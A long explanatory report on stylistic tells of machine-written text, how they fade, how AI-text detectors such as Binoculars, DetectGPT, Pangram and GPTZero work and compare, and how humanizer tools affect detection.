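Paech and colleagues developed two ways to remove thousands of tells at once. The first, the Antislop Sampler, works while the model writes. When a banned word, phrase or sentence pattern appears, the sampler goes back to where the banned text began, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. It multiplies that probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength setting between 0 and 1, so a banned word can still appear where nothing else fits.

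Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the runner-up, "mural", 0.05%. Setting s to 0.2 lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.99%. The sampler discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "tapestry", so the sampler discards it, and "tapestry" is the only candidate left.

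At full strength, the sampler removed all 8,000 banned patterns from the text and eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a model that overused it. Writing quality, as scored by GPT-5, did not fall. But the sampler produced text 69% more slowly with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% more slowly with 8,000.

The second method avoids this delay by training the model itself. Each training example contains an unfinished text, the token that would begin a banned phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. The training penalizes changes to the rest of the vocabulary. In Gemma 3 12B, this removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns, depending on the length of the list. Writing quality scored between 67.3 and 68.9 out of 100, compared with 67.8 before training. Direct preference optimization, a standard way of training on preferred and rejected answers, removed slightly less and lowered the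 quality score to between 54.6 and 63.0.

The new method sometimes made the models perform slightly worse. With the shortest list, Gemma's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 59.0% to 55.9%, and its score for long stories fell from 51.3 to 47.5. The method removed only 66% of the patterns in Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers had to limit the training to avoid damage. Other AI models judged the writing, so human readers might disagree about its quality.

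Simpler measures also work. Boggia found that a one-line instruction reduced "not X but Y" in Italian text by between half and nearly three quarters, and that a small trained add-on removed it almost entirely. Since people use the construction too, he recommends adjusting the add-on until the model matches the human rate for each genre. The construction's frequency would then no longer distinguish the model's text from human writing.

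### How writers remove a tell

Writers can also delete a word once they know that readers associate it with chatbots. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers pointed them out in widely read papers. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept falling.

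Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop. They also point to a difference in publicity, since two early papers that named words such as "intricate" had 87 and 58 citations, while their own paper on "significant" had 11. "Significant" is also too ordinary to arouse much suspicion.

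The timing is good evidence that writers started the decline, but weaker evidence of what kept it going. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) notes that such reversals may reflect changes in writers' habits, in their prompts or in the models. Writers can also reduce these words with a prompt instead of deleting them by hand. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", those words became rarer but did not disappear.

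Em dashes, by contrast, have become more common despite the publicity. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) examined 69,632 medical preprints from 2020 to 2025 and found that the share with at least one em dash in the Discussion section rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% after it. According to the Pew Research Center, em dashes were still becoming more common on the open web in early 2026, long after people had begun to call the mark the "ChatGPT hyphen".

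### How people adopt or avoid a model's style

A tell can also fade because people start to write and speak like the models. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" became more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in papers. But speakers often prepare talks in writing, so a chatbot may have supplied the words.

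Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for speech that a chatbot could not have written. They started with 1.4 million English podcast episodes, which run to April 2026 in the latest version of the study. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges, and used a classifier trained on human judgments to remove those that sounded scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, totaling 737,083 hours.

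To identify the words ChatGPT overuses, researchers had OpenAI's models polish human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. They then used a synthetic control to estimate how common each overused word would have been without ChatGPT. The control was a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, chosen to match the overused word's frequency closely before ChatGPT's release.

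Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate (for example, 1.44% of episodes instead of 1%), with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The share was 32% above the estimate in education podcasts and 31% above it in business podcasts, but slightly below it in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

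An experiment with 496 people suggests how this happens. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the test came so soon after the game, it can't show how long the effect lasts.

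Adoption on this scale does little to erase a strong tell. Even if people's use of "delves" had grown by 44%, models would still account for most of its 28-fold rise in biomedical abstracts. If models use a word only one and a half times as often as people do, the same growth would remove almost all of the difference.

Adoption can also reverse. Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample covering all subjects. Newer models' lower use of the word may explain part of the fall, but less exposure should only return speech to its old level. Speakers are more likely to be avoiding "delve" deliberately than copying the newer models' avoidance of it, because Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in words that ChatGPT disfavours.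 "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which have attracted less attention, stayed above their estimates.

People have good reason to avoid writing like a machine. 99% Invisible reports that a Reddit user accused Bryan Vance, a newsletter journalist, of using ChatGPT because of his em dashes. Vance still uses them, but Goedecke writes that others who like em dashes have given them up. Larger collections of text also show signs of avoidance. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports that social posts moved towards model-era patterns in early 2023 and partly back by 2024. It infers this from how predictable the texts were to language models, which can't show what the writers intended.

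For the University of Amsterdam thesis *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) asked participants to edit a news article so that it read more convincingly as human. Each edited version went to the next participant in a chain, who had to distinguish it from the output of a simulated model that had already learned the earlier participants' tricks. In every chain, participants kept finding changes that they thought made the text more human until the experiment ended.

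The edits steadily made the vocabulary less varied but did not systematically change sentence complexity. Errors increased only slightly, and only in the early rounds, so adding mistakes was not the main strategy. The narrower vocabulary may be an effective disguise, since Shan, Lee and Hao found varied vocabulary in fully generated text. But the participants judged their own success, and writers under real suspicion may behave differently.

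### How long the tells lasted

The table compares three well-known tells. Its dates for first notice are approximate, because people often discussed a tell online before researchers measured it.

| Tell | First notice | First measured decline | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | March to April 2024 | April 2024, in arXiv abstracts | Below its expected level in podcasts |
| Em dash | Around 2024 | By March 2026, in GPT-5.4 | Rare in ChatGPT's prose, still frequent in Claude's |
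| "Not X but Y" | By December 2024 | No clear decline | Still overused by some models in speeches |

"Delve" was a useful sign of machine-written text for about two years. Few people knew about the sign for the first 16 months after ChatGPT's release. Once it was publicized, arXiv authors began dropping the word within weeks, but it remained far more common than expected in biomedical abstracts throughout 2024. By the time GPT-5 was released in August 2025, OpenAI's models were much less likely to use it. Yakura and colleagues report that later versions remove it when they edit, so in a recent text the word may be slight evidence of a human writer.

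The em dash became a sign of ChatGPT with GPT-4o in May 2024 and had stopped being one by early 2026. It lasted longer for Claude, which still overused the mark in The Economist's test. "Not X but Y" has lasted the longest after becoming known as a tell. Juzek and Ward cite an online article that had presented it as a giveaway by December 2024, and Boggia still found an excess in some genres in July 2026.

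"Delve" and ChatGPT's em dash have largely disappeared as tells, but in other cases new habits have replaced old ones. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that the Korean words for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore" were becoming less common. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, produced these words most often. The words still rising in 2026, including those for "suggest" and "structural", were the ones newer models produced. A decline in the old words would therefore be poor evidence that authors were using models less.

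The replacement also seems to happen at about the same time across companies. In texts about health misinformation, Rudnicka and Juzek found that a model's year, 2024 or 2026, predicted its style better than its model family did. This may be because the companies buy training text from the same suppliers. The Korean study concludes that researchers should publish full tables of word frequencies instead of fixed lists of suspicious words, so that others can identify new tells as models change.

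## How detectors judge a text by its style

Any list of suspicious words goes out of date as models change, so most detectors compute a score from the whole text. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. People who use chatbots a lot can also recognise machine-written text by eye, and a group of them can rival the best software.

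### Perplexity

A language model can score an existing text as well as write a new one. For each token, the detector takes the probability p that the model gives it after the preceding tokens, and converts this into a "surprise" of −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 12.5% has a surprise of 3 bits. The average over all L tokens is the text's log-perplexity:

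log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log₂ p(token given the preceding tokens)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the average surprise is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens.

Models mostly write tokens that they rate as probable, while people more often choose less likely ones, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. GPTZero, one of the first popular detectors, started in January 2023 with perplexity and "burstiness" (how much perplexity varies within a text), then switched to a trained classifier that autumn. Perplexity alone still works fairly well on older models. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used it to separate human answers from those of ChatGPT and Mistral 7B, with an AUROC of about 0.91.

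The method's main weakness is that the detector does not see the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Anyone who knows the request would expect the word "capybara", but without the request the word is very improbable in a passage about black holes. The passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text, so a detector that relied on perplexity would have attributed it to a person. Such a detector could also mistake a person's field report about cold, cloudy weather for a machine's, because its sentences are predictable no matter who writes them.

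### Comparing a text with altered copies

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A model's text tends to be close to the most probable wording of its content, so almost any small change makes it less probable. Changes to a person's text may make it more or less probable.

The software hides random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the text, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. It makes 100 such copies. The detector then computes the gap between the log-probability of the original text x and the average for the copies x̃:

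d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

It divides this gap by the standard deviation of the copies' values. Suppose a text has a log-probability of −200 and its copies average −215, with a standard deviation of 5. The result is 3, which points to the model. If another text of the same length has a log-probability of −180 and its copies average −182, with the same standard deviation, the result is only 0.4. This suggests a human writer, even though the second text is more predictable than the first.

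On news articles, DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.97 across five models, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method of the same kind. But in those tests, the model that wrote the articles also scored them. Accuracy fell when a different model did the scoring, and a teacher usually doesn't know which model to suspect. ChatGPT also did not provide the probabilities needed for scoring. The 100 copies make the method slow. A successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), avoids most of that work by comparing the tokens in the text with alternatives that could have followed the same preceding words.

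### The Binoculars ratio

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, deals with the capybara problem by estimating how surprising any continuation would have been at each point in the text. It uses two closely related models. The first supplies the text's ordinary log-perplexity. The detector also takes the first model's probabilities p₁ for every possible next token v, and computes how surprising those tokens would be on average under the second model's probabilities p₂. This is the cross-perplexity:

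log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σ Σ p₁(v) log₂ p₂(v)

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer one over the positions in the text. The score is the ratio of the two measures:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

Human texts score around 1 on average, and the detector flags anything below 0.901. The capybara passage had a high log-perplexity of 2.20, but its cross-perplexity was even higher, at about 3.0. The ratio was 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flagged the passage.

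In its inventors' own tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones, without any training on ChatGPT's output. It did worse on o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, ran it on 30 articles by GPT-4o and 30 by o1-pro. With the more lenient of its two standard thresholds, it detected all of GPT-4o's articles and 73% of o1-pro's. With the stricter one, it detected 97% of GPT-4o's and 10% of o1-pro's.

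### Why much-copied human text looks machine-written

Hans and colleagues tested the detector Binoculars on eleven famous texts, and three scored below the threshold, in the range for machine-written text. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside that range. A model's training text contains many copies of such documents, and each copy raises the probability the model assigns to the same next words, until it can predict the document almost word for word.

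Dividing by the cross-perplexity does not solve this problem. Suppose both models give the next word of a famous sentence a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%. The actual word has a surprise of 0.15 bits and the average surprise is 0.47 bits, so the ratio is 0.32. The ratio would return to 1 if the alternative appeared one time in ten, but a famous document contains the more likely word nearly every time. DetectGPT has the same weakness, since almost any change to a memorized sentence makes it less probable.

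Formulaic writing probably has a milder version of the same problem. Thousands of contracts and laboratory reports contain nearly identical sentences, and a person writing another one has little reason to change the wording. Flagging such text is acceptable for some purposes, since the wording is not original, but the flag is still wrong if it is taken to mean that a machine wrote the text.

### Trained classifiers

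The other main kind of detector is a neural network that learns from examples. Its developer collects texts by people and by models, labels them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the labels. The network can use any difference that helps, including patterns that nobody has named. Chatbots tend to give longer answers than people, so a carelessly trained network may learn to detect long answers instead of machine-written ones. Baidya and colleagues prevented this by pairing each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length.

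All five standard networks they trained reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on text from the same source as their training data, but did worse when the subject matter and the model changed. Mitchell and colleagues had seen the same thing with earlier classifiers, which matched DetectGPT on English news but failed on German news. Probability-based detectors have a different weakness. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) note in *Triospect* that superficial changes to a text can mislead them.

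In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they trained their commercial detector, Pangram. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human text in the training set, a model writes a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length, which Emi and Spero call a synthetic mirror. For a two-star review of a café, the prompt asks for a two-star review of that café with the same number of words. Topic, length and rating don't help distinguish the two texts, so the network has to learn from the style.

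More examples of this kind soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each type of writing, because most texts were so easy to classify that the network learned nothing further from them. Emi and Spero therefore searched for difficult ones:

1. They ran the partly trained classifier on the whole pool of human documents.
2. They selected up to 10,000 documents of each type that it had wrongly flagged.
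3. They generated a mirror for each of these and added both texts to the training set.
4. They retrained the classifier, and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

If the developers added only the wrongly flagged human reviews, the network might learn that reviews of that sort are always human. When each review is paired with its mirror, a machine-written version, the network has to learn what distinguishes the two.

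The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents kept out of this process, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on encyclopedia articles. These are the company's own figures, and they are not entirely consistent. For emails, which the training set did not include, the report gives false positive rates of both 0.00% and 0.8%. The pool contained only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for the search for difficult examples, although schools are among the detector's obvious users.

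### Detection by eye

Russell and colleagues paid freelancers to judge whether people or machines had written 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications, and the other half were written by models given the same titles. Four of the freelancers rarely used chatbots or did not use them for writing. These four did little better than guessing, flagging 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet they rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

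Five others used chatbots for writing or editing all the time. With no training or feedback, they caught about 93% of the machine-written articles in the same first batch of 60 and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. These five then judged all 300 articles, including some that models had rewritten to escape detection. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when it missed an article by o1-pro.

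The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and quotations in 22.3%. In quotations, for instance, made-up experts all tended to speak in the same polished way as the article around them. Experienced readers knew which words models overuse, but readers without much experience wrongly treated any unusual word as a sign of a machine. These less experienced readers also mistook a neutral tone for machine writing, which led them to flag many human articles.

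The experienced readers were much less reliable individually than when their votes were combined. One identified only 17% of o1-pro's unaltered articles as machine-written, because the model used contractions and slang and this reader took informality as a sign of human writing. Another, who relied heavily on vocabulary, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch with Claude's articles. Combining the votes worked because the five readers looked for different things and seldom made the same mistake. One of them noticed names, for example, and 70% of Claude's articles contained the name Emily or Sarah.

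A single teacher who is good at spotting chatbot prose is therefore less reliable than the headline result suggests. A panel of five would cost $10 per article at the study's rate of $2 per reader. The readers also knew the models of 2024, and some of the words they relied on have since become less common in model output.

A chatbot can judge the text instead, but it performed poorly in this study. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a text was machine-written, it caught all the articles GPT-4o had written but only 57% of those by o1-pro. When they gave it a guide based on the experienced readers' cues and told it to reason step by step, it caught 87% of o1-pro's articles and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones.

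### Comparing commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an older open-source classifier based on RoBERTa. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, report no financial interest in any of the four. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and had each of four models write a counterpart to every passage from a prompt that gave the passage's topic and length. The table shows the commercial detectors' error rates by type of text. The first figure in each pair is the false positive rate, and the second is the share of Claude Opus 4's texts that the detector missed.

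| Text | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 0% | 1.0% / 5.0% | 2.2% / 4.4% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.0% | 0% / 2.1% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.2% |

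Errors were generally more common in short texts, which give a detector less to measure. The figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and type of text that best separated the human and machine passages in the test itself. A school can't do this with essays of unknown origin. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all detectors and types of text, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts, GPTZero 2.9% and Pangram 2.2%. At the same threshold, the RoBERTa classifier, trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages.

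Jabarian and Imas also tested about 160 human passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of any type and GPTZero at most 3.3%, while Originality.ai did not score some of them. The detectors missed machine text more often than they wrongly flagged human text. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, but these percentages seem to represent four and two items out of nine. At least one of the short machine texts is a model's refusal to write the requested piece, which should be easy to detect.

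Each detector uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.5 on one is not comparable with 0.5 on another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that the user first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate the user will tolerate. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how many machine texts each one misses. The results for Claude Opus 4 were as follows.

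| Policy cap | Pangram missed | Originality.ai missed | GPTZero missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.76% | 51.29% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.04% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.68% | 2.91% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.77% | 2.91% |

GPTZero's result changes abruptly because about 0.7% of the human passages scored above 0.9, as did nearly all the machine texts. No threshold excluded those human passages without also missing the machine texts. A school that allows up to 1% of human texts to be wrongly flagged could use GPTZero, but one with a limit of 0.5% would catch nothing.

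This test has too few passages to show whether a detector meets the strictest cap, 0.01%. One wrongly flagged passage out of 1,992 is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and Pangram and Originality.ai each wrongly flagged one when set to that cap. A detector that wrongly flagged none of the 1,992 could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

### Tests on 2026 models

Lee (2026) tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors for the research group Epoch AI, using texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human texts as machine-written. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of which were fiction.

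When the models received a basic prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", Pangram missed none of the 297 texts, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Lee also showed each model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style, using the same topics as the basic prompts. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages.

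Some of these misses were verdicts of "mixed", which Lee counted as misses because a model had written the whole passage. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%. Even so, a writer who gives a chatbot a few samples of earlier work, perhaps only to get a more natural style, may produce text that detectors often miss.

The low false positive rates in both tests are good evidence, but they apply to old writing. Researchers choose passages from before ChatGPT to be sure a person wrote them. Pangram's training pool also consisted of publicly available text from before 2022, including 15 million reviews and 7 million samples from books, so it may have contained some of the test passages. People's writing has also changed since then. A detector may be more likely to falsely flag someone who has picked up words that chatbots often use, or who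 uses a chatbot to correct grammar, than a blogger from 2015.

### Writers who use English as a second language

The best-known evidence of unfair false positives is Liang and colleagues' 2023 paper *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, cited by Hans and colleagues. It found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The likely reason is that the essays had low perplexity. Learners tend to use common words and simple sentences, to which language models assign high probabilities. Their mistakes raise perplexity, but apparently there were too few to offset the effect of the simple language.

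Later detectors have done much better on such essays. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of 91 TOEFL essays from Liang and colleagues' test, which they had kept out of its training data. With only 91 essays, the true rate could still be about 3%. In larger collections, Pangram flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. Its training pool included 165,000 texts by non-native writers, which probably explains much of the improvement. Emi and Spero also report that an updated version of GPTZero wrongly flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" does not count as a flag.

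Pangram's makers produced those figures, including the ones for their competitor. The inventors of Binoculars also tested their own detector, which correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website where learners ask for help with their English. Detectors can therefore judge by style, and even use probabilities, without the large bias of 2023. But neither Jabarian and Imas nor Lee tested learners' essays as a separate group, so no independent test has yet confirmed this for current detectors.

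Binoculars gave the same result after someone had corrected the essays' grammar. But the collection dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so the result is weak evidence about essays that a modern chatbot has polished and offers little reassurance to the student with the field report.

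## What humanizer tools do to detection

The low error rates of the best commercial detectors apply to text that nobody has tried to disguise. A humanizer rewrites a model's output so that style-based detectors classify it as human writing. Students use humanizers to hand in machine-written assignments, and marketers use them on blog posts they want search engines to treat as human work. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that large technology companies and small start-ups use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors.

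Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected some of the humanizer companies' promises in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. One company, Undetectable AI, refunds the cost of a rewrite if a detector flags it, and in March 2026 it advertised more than 22 million users. Constantin (2026) concludes in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that such tools now beat the detectors. Published tests are less conclusive, with results that depend on the tool, the detector and the date.

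### What the tools change

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. Its three authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector Pangram. The paper found that some tools keep each sentence and replace individual words with synonyms. Others are language models instructed or trained to write in a more human way, and these may reword, add or delete whole sentences.

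Replacing words one by one can produce what Pangram (2025) calls tortured phrases, such as "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." in one student essay. Such phrases are weak evidence on their own, because people writing in a second language also choose odd synonyms.

Masrour and colleagues rated eight of the tools as fluent. Four others lowered the quality of the text but kept its message, and seven often added nonsense, such as invented citations or a row of question marks. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare passages from before and after humanizing and choose the more coherent version. It chose the humanized version 3% of the time for the worst tools, 15% for the middle group and only 26% even for the fluent ones.

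Karr and colleagues measured what Undetectable AI did to 2,568 scholarly abstracts. The share of words with ten or more characters fell from 18.4% to 13.8%, and the share of typical academic words from 15.7% to 12.1%. The average abstract grew from 180 to 229 words, but its vocabulary became less varied. Participants in Mezeklieva's experiment also narrowed the vocabulary when they tried to make an article look human-written. Detectors tend to give higher scores to abstracts with many long and academic words, but the correlation is modest, so these changes probably explain only part of the tool's success.

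### Paraphrasing in 2023

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) showed that rewriting could easily defeat the early detectors. They trained a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, on passages from different English translations of the same novels. Two translations of a paragraph have the same content but different wording, so the model could learn from them how to reword text while keeping its meaning.

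"Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense" used DIPPER to rewrite passages by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and set each detector to flag 1% of human texts. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the passages before rewriting and 4.6% after rewriting at the strongest setting. GPTZero caught 13.9% before and 1.2% after. RankGen, a lesser-known detector, improved from 13.5% to 28.5%. By an automatic measure of meaning, 94% of the rewrites were about as close to their originals as human paraphrases usually are.

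Krishna and colleagues proposed countering paraphrasing by searching a provider's stored outputs for text with a similar meaning, since paraphrasing leaves the meaning mostly intact. With 15 million stored outputs, this method found 80% to 97% of the paraphrases and wrongly matched 1% of human texts.

### Retraining a detector

Masrour and colleagues say the 2023 result set off the boom in humanizers. They responded by training a detector on humanized text. They ran both human and machine-written documents through the fluent tools, kept the original labels and added the results to the training data. Because a tool's traces appeared under both labels, the detector had to find differences that survive rewriting. Each tool's subscription limited how much it would rewrite, so humanized text made up only 0.68% of the data, and the researchers repeated that text 18 times to compensate.

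The table shows the results on student essays at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Machine essays caught | Humanized essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram Labs' model, not trained on humanized text | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram Labs' model, trained on humanized text | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

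The new training data raised the catch rate for humanized essays by 24 percentage points, but it also raised false positives from about 3 to 34 per 1,000 human essays. When both versions were set to flag 5% of human essays, their catch rates were much closer, at 95.7% and 98.3%, so most of the apparent gain came from flagging more text of any kind. Training on output from all the tools, including the poor ones, raised the catch rate to 98.9% and the false positive rate to 6.0%.

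Pangram has to decide how many false accusations it will accept. It says several of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI-generated. It also says most of the humanized texts it misses are badly garbled. A teacher might notice the garbling, but might also take it for the work of a weak writer.

Masrour and colleagues then attacked their own detector. They collected humanized essays the detector had missed and trained GPT-4o to rewrite text in the same way. The detector still caught 93.2% of the resulting essays, and the rewriting was only about as fluent as that of the middle group of tools. This is encouraging for detection, but the company was testing its own product against an attack its staff designed.

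### Two tests with opposite results

In an independent check in August 2025, Jabarian and Imas put all their machine-written passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram still missed very few of them, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages of most types. The two economists expected an arms race and did not expect their results to last.

A year later, Karr and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result for Pangram. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite with the full article available, and a new abstract written from the article. They then ran everything through Undetectable AI.

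| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Humanizer | StealthGPT, default settings | Undetectable AI, version 11 |
| Texts | Reviews, blogs, news, novels, résumés | Scholarly abstracts |
| Threshold | Tuned to each type of text in the main results | 0.50 throughout |
| Humanized text missed by Pangram | 0% to 5% | 97% to 99% |
| Humanized text missed by GPTZero | 26% to 77% | 96% |

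The choice of humanizer is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Masrour and colleagues included StealthGPT in their training data as one of the fluent tools, but left out Undetectable AI, which they had placed in the worst group. If the commercial detector was trained on similar data, Jabarian and Imas tested it on a tool from its training data, StealthGPT, while Karr and colleagues tested it on one that was less well represented there, Undetectable AI. In Pangram's own figures from August 2025, the detector caught 95.6% of StealthGPT's output and 90.3% of Undetectable AI's, its lowest rate among 20 tools.

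The thresholds may also be part of the explanation. In Jabarian and Imas's main results, Pangram's tuned threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 0.008 for Amazon reviews. The humanized versions of recent abstracts in the later study scored 0.03 to 0.04 on average, which would be flagged as machine-written at those thresholds but not at 0.50. Thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned threshold for novels was close to 1 and Pangram still caught every humanized novel passage.

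The mixture of texts matters less. Two thirds of the machine-labelled abstracts were edited versions of human ones, which are harder to detect. Before humanizing, Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the whole set but under 3% of the abstracts Gemini wrote from scratch, so the humanizer must account for most of the misses after humanizing.

Karr and colleagues also had GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judge the texts. It flagged 70% to 80% of the humanized versions, but also 47% of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which makes it useless as a detector. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense. In early 2025, Masrour and colleagues had described Undetectable AI's output as poorly written, with typos, so a journal editor might have rejected some of the texts that the software missed.

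### How long an advantage lasts

Later figures suggest that Undetectable AI did not stay ahead of detectors for long. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses data from a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers on the same texts every month. In October 2026, seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's rewrites an average probability of 0.13 of being human-written.

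Pangram caught about 90% of the tool's output in late August 2025. Karr and colleagues published their result at the end of August 2026 but did not say when they ran the tests. If the three sets of figures are comparable, the advantage lasted less than 14 months but probably at least one or two. This estimate is rough because the texts and detectors differed, and the tool's version may have too. The leaderboard's writers also had no reason to choose the setting for scholarly articles that Karr and colleagues used.

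Over the same period, StealthGPT seems to have become better at evading detection. Pangram caught nearly all its output in 2025, but on the October 2026 leaderboard, seven detectors gave its rewrites an average human probability of 0.60. Nine of the 11 tools scored at least that high, so humanizers were mostly ahead at that point, although the average could hide a detector that did much better. Their advantage also may not last, because a school that keeps an essay can run it through a later version of the detector.

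Detectors retrained after each new humanizer appears will always be somewhat behind. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram seem to respond more to traces of instruction training than to machine authorship itself. If so, a humanizer only has to remove those traces to avoid detection.

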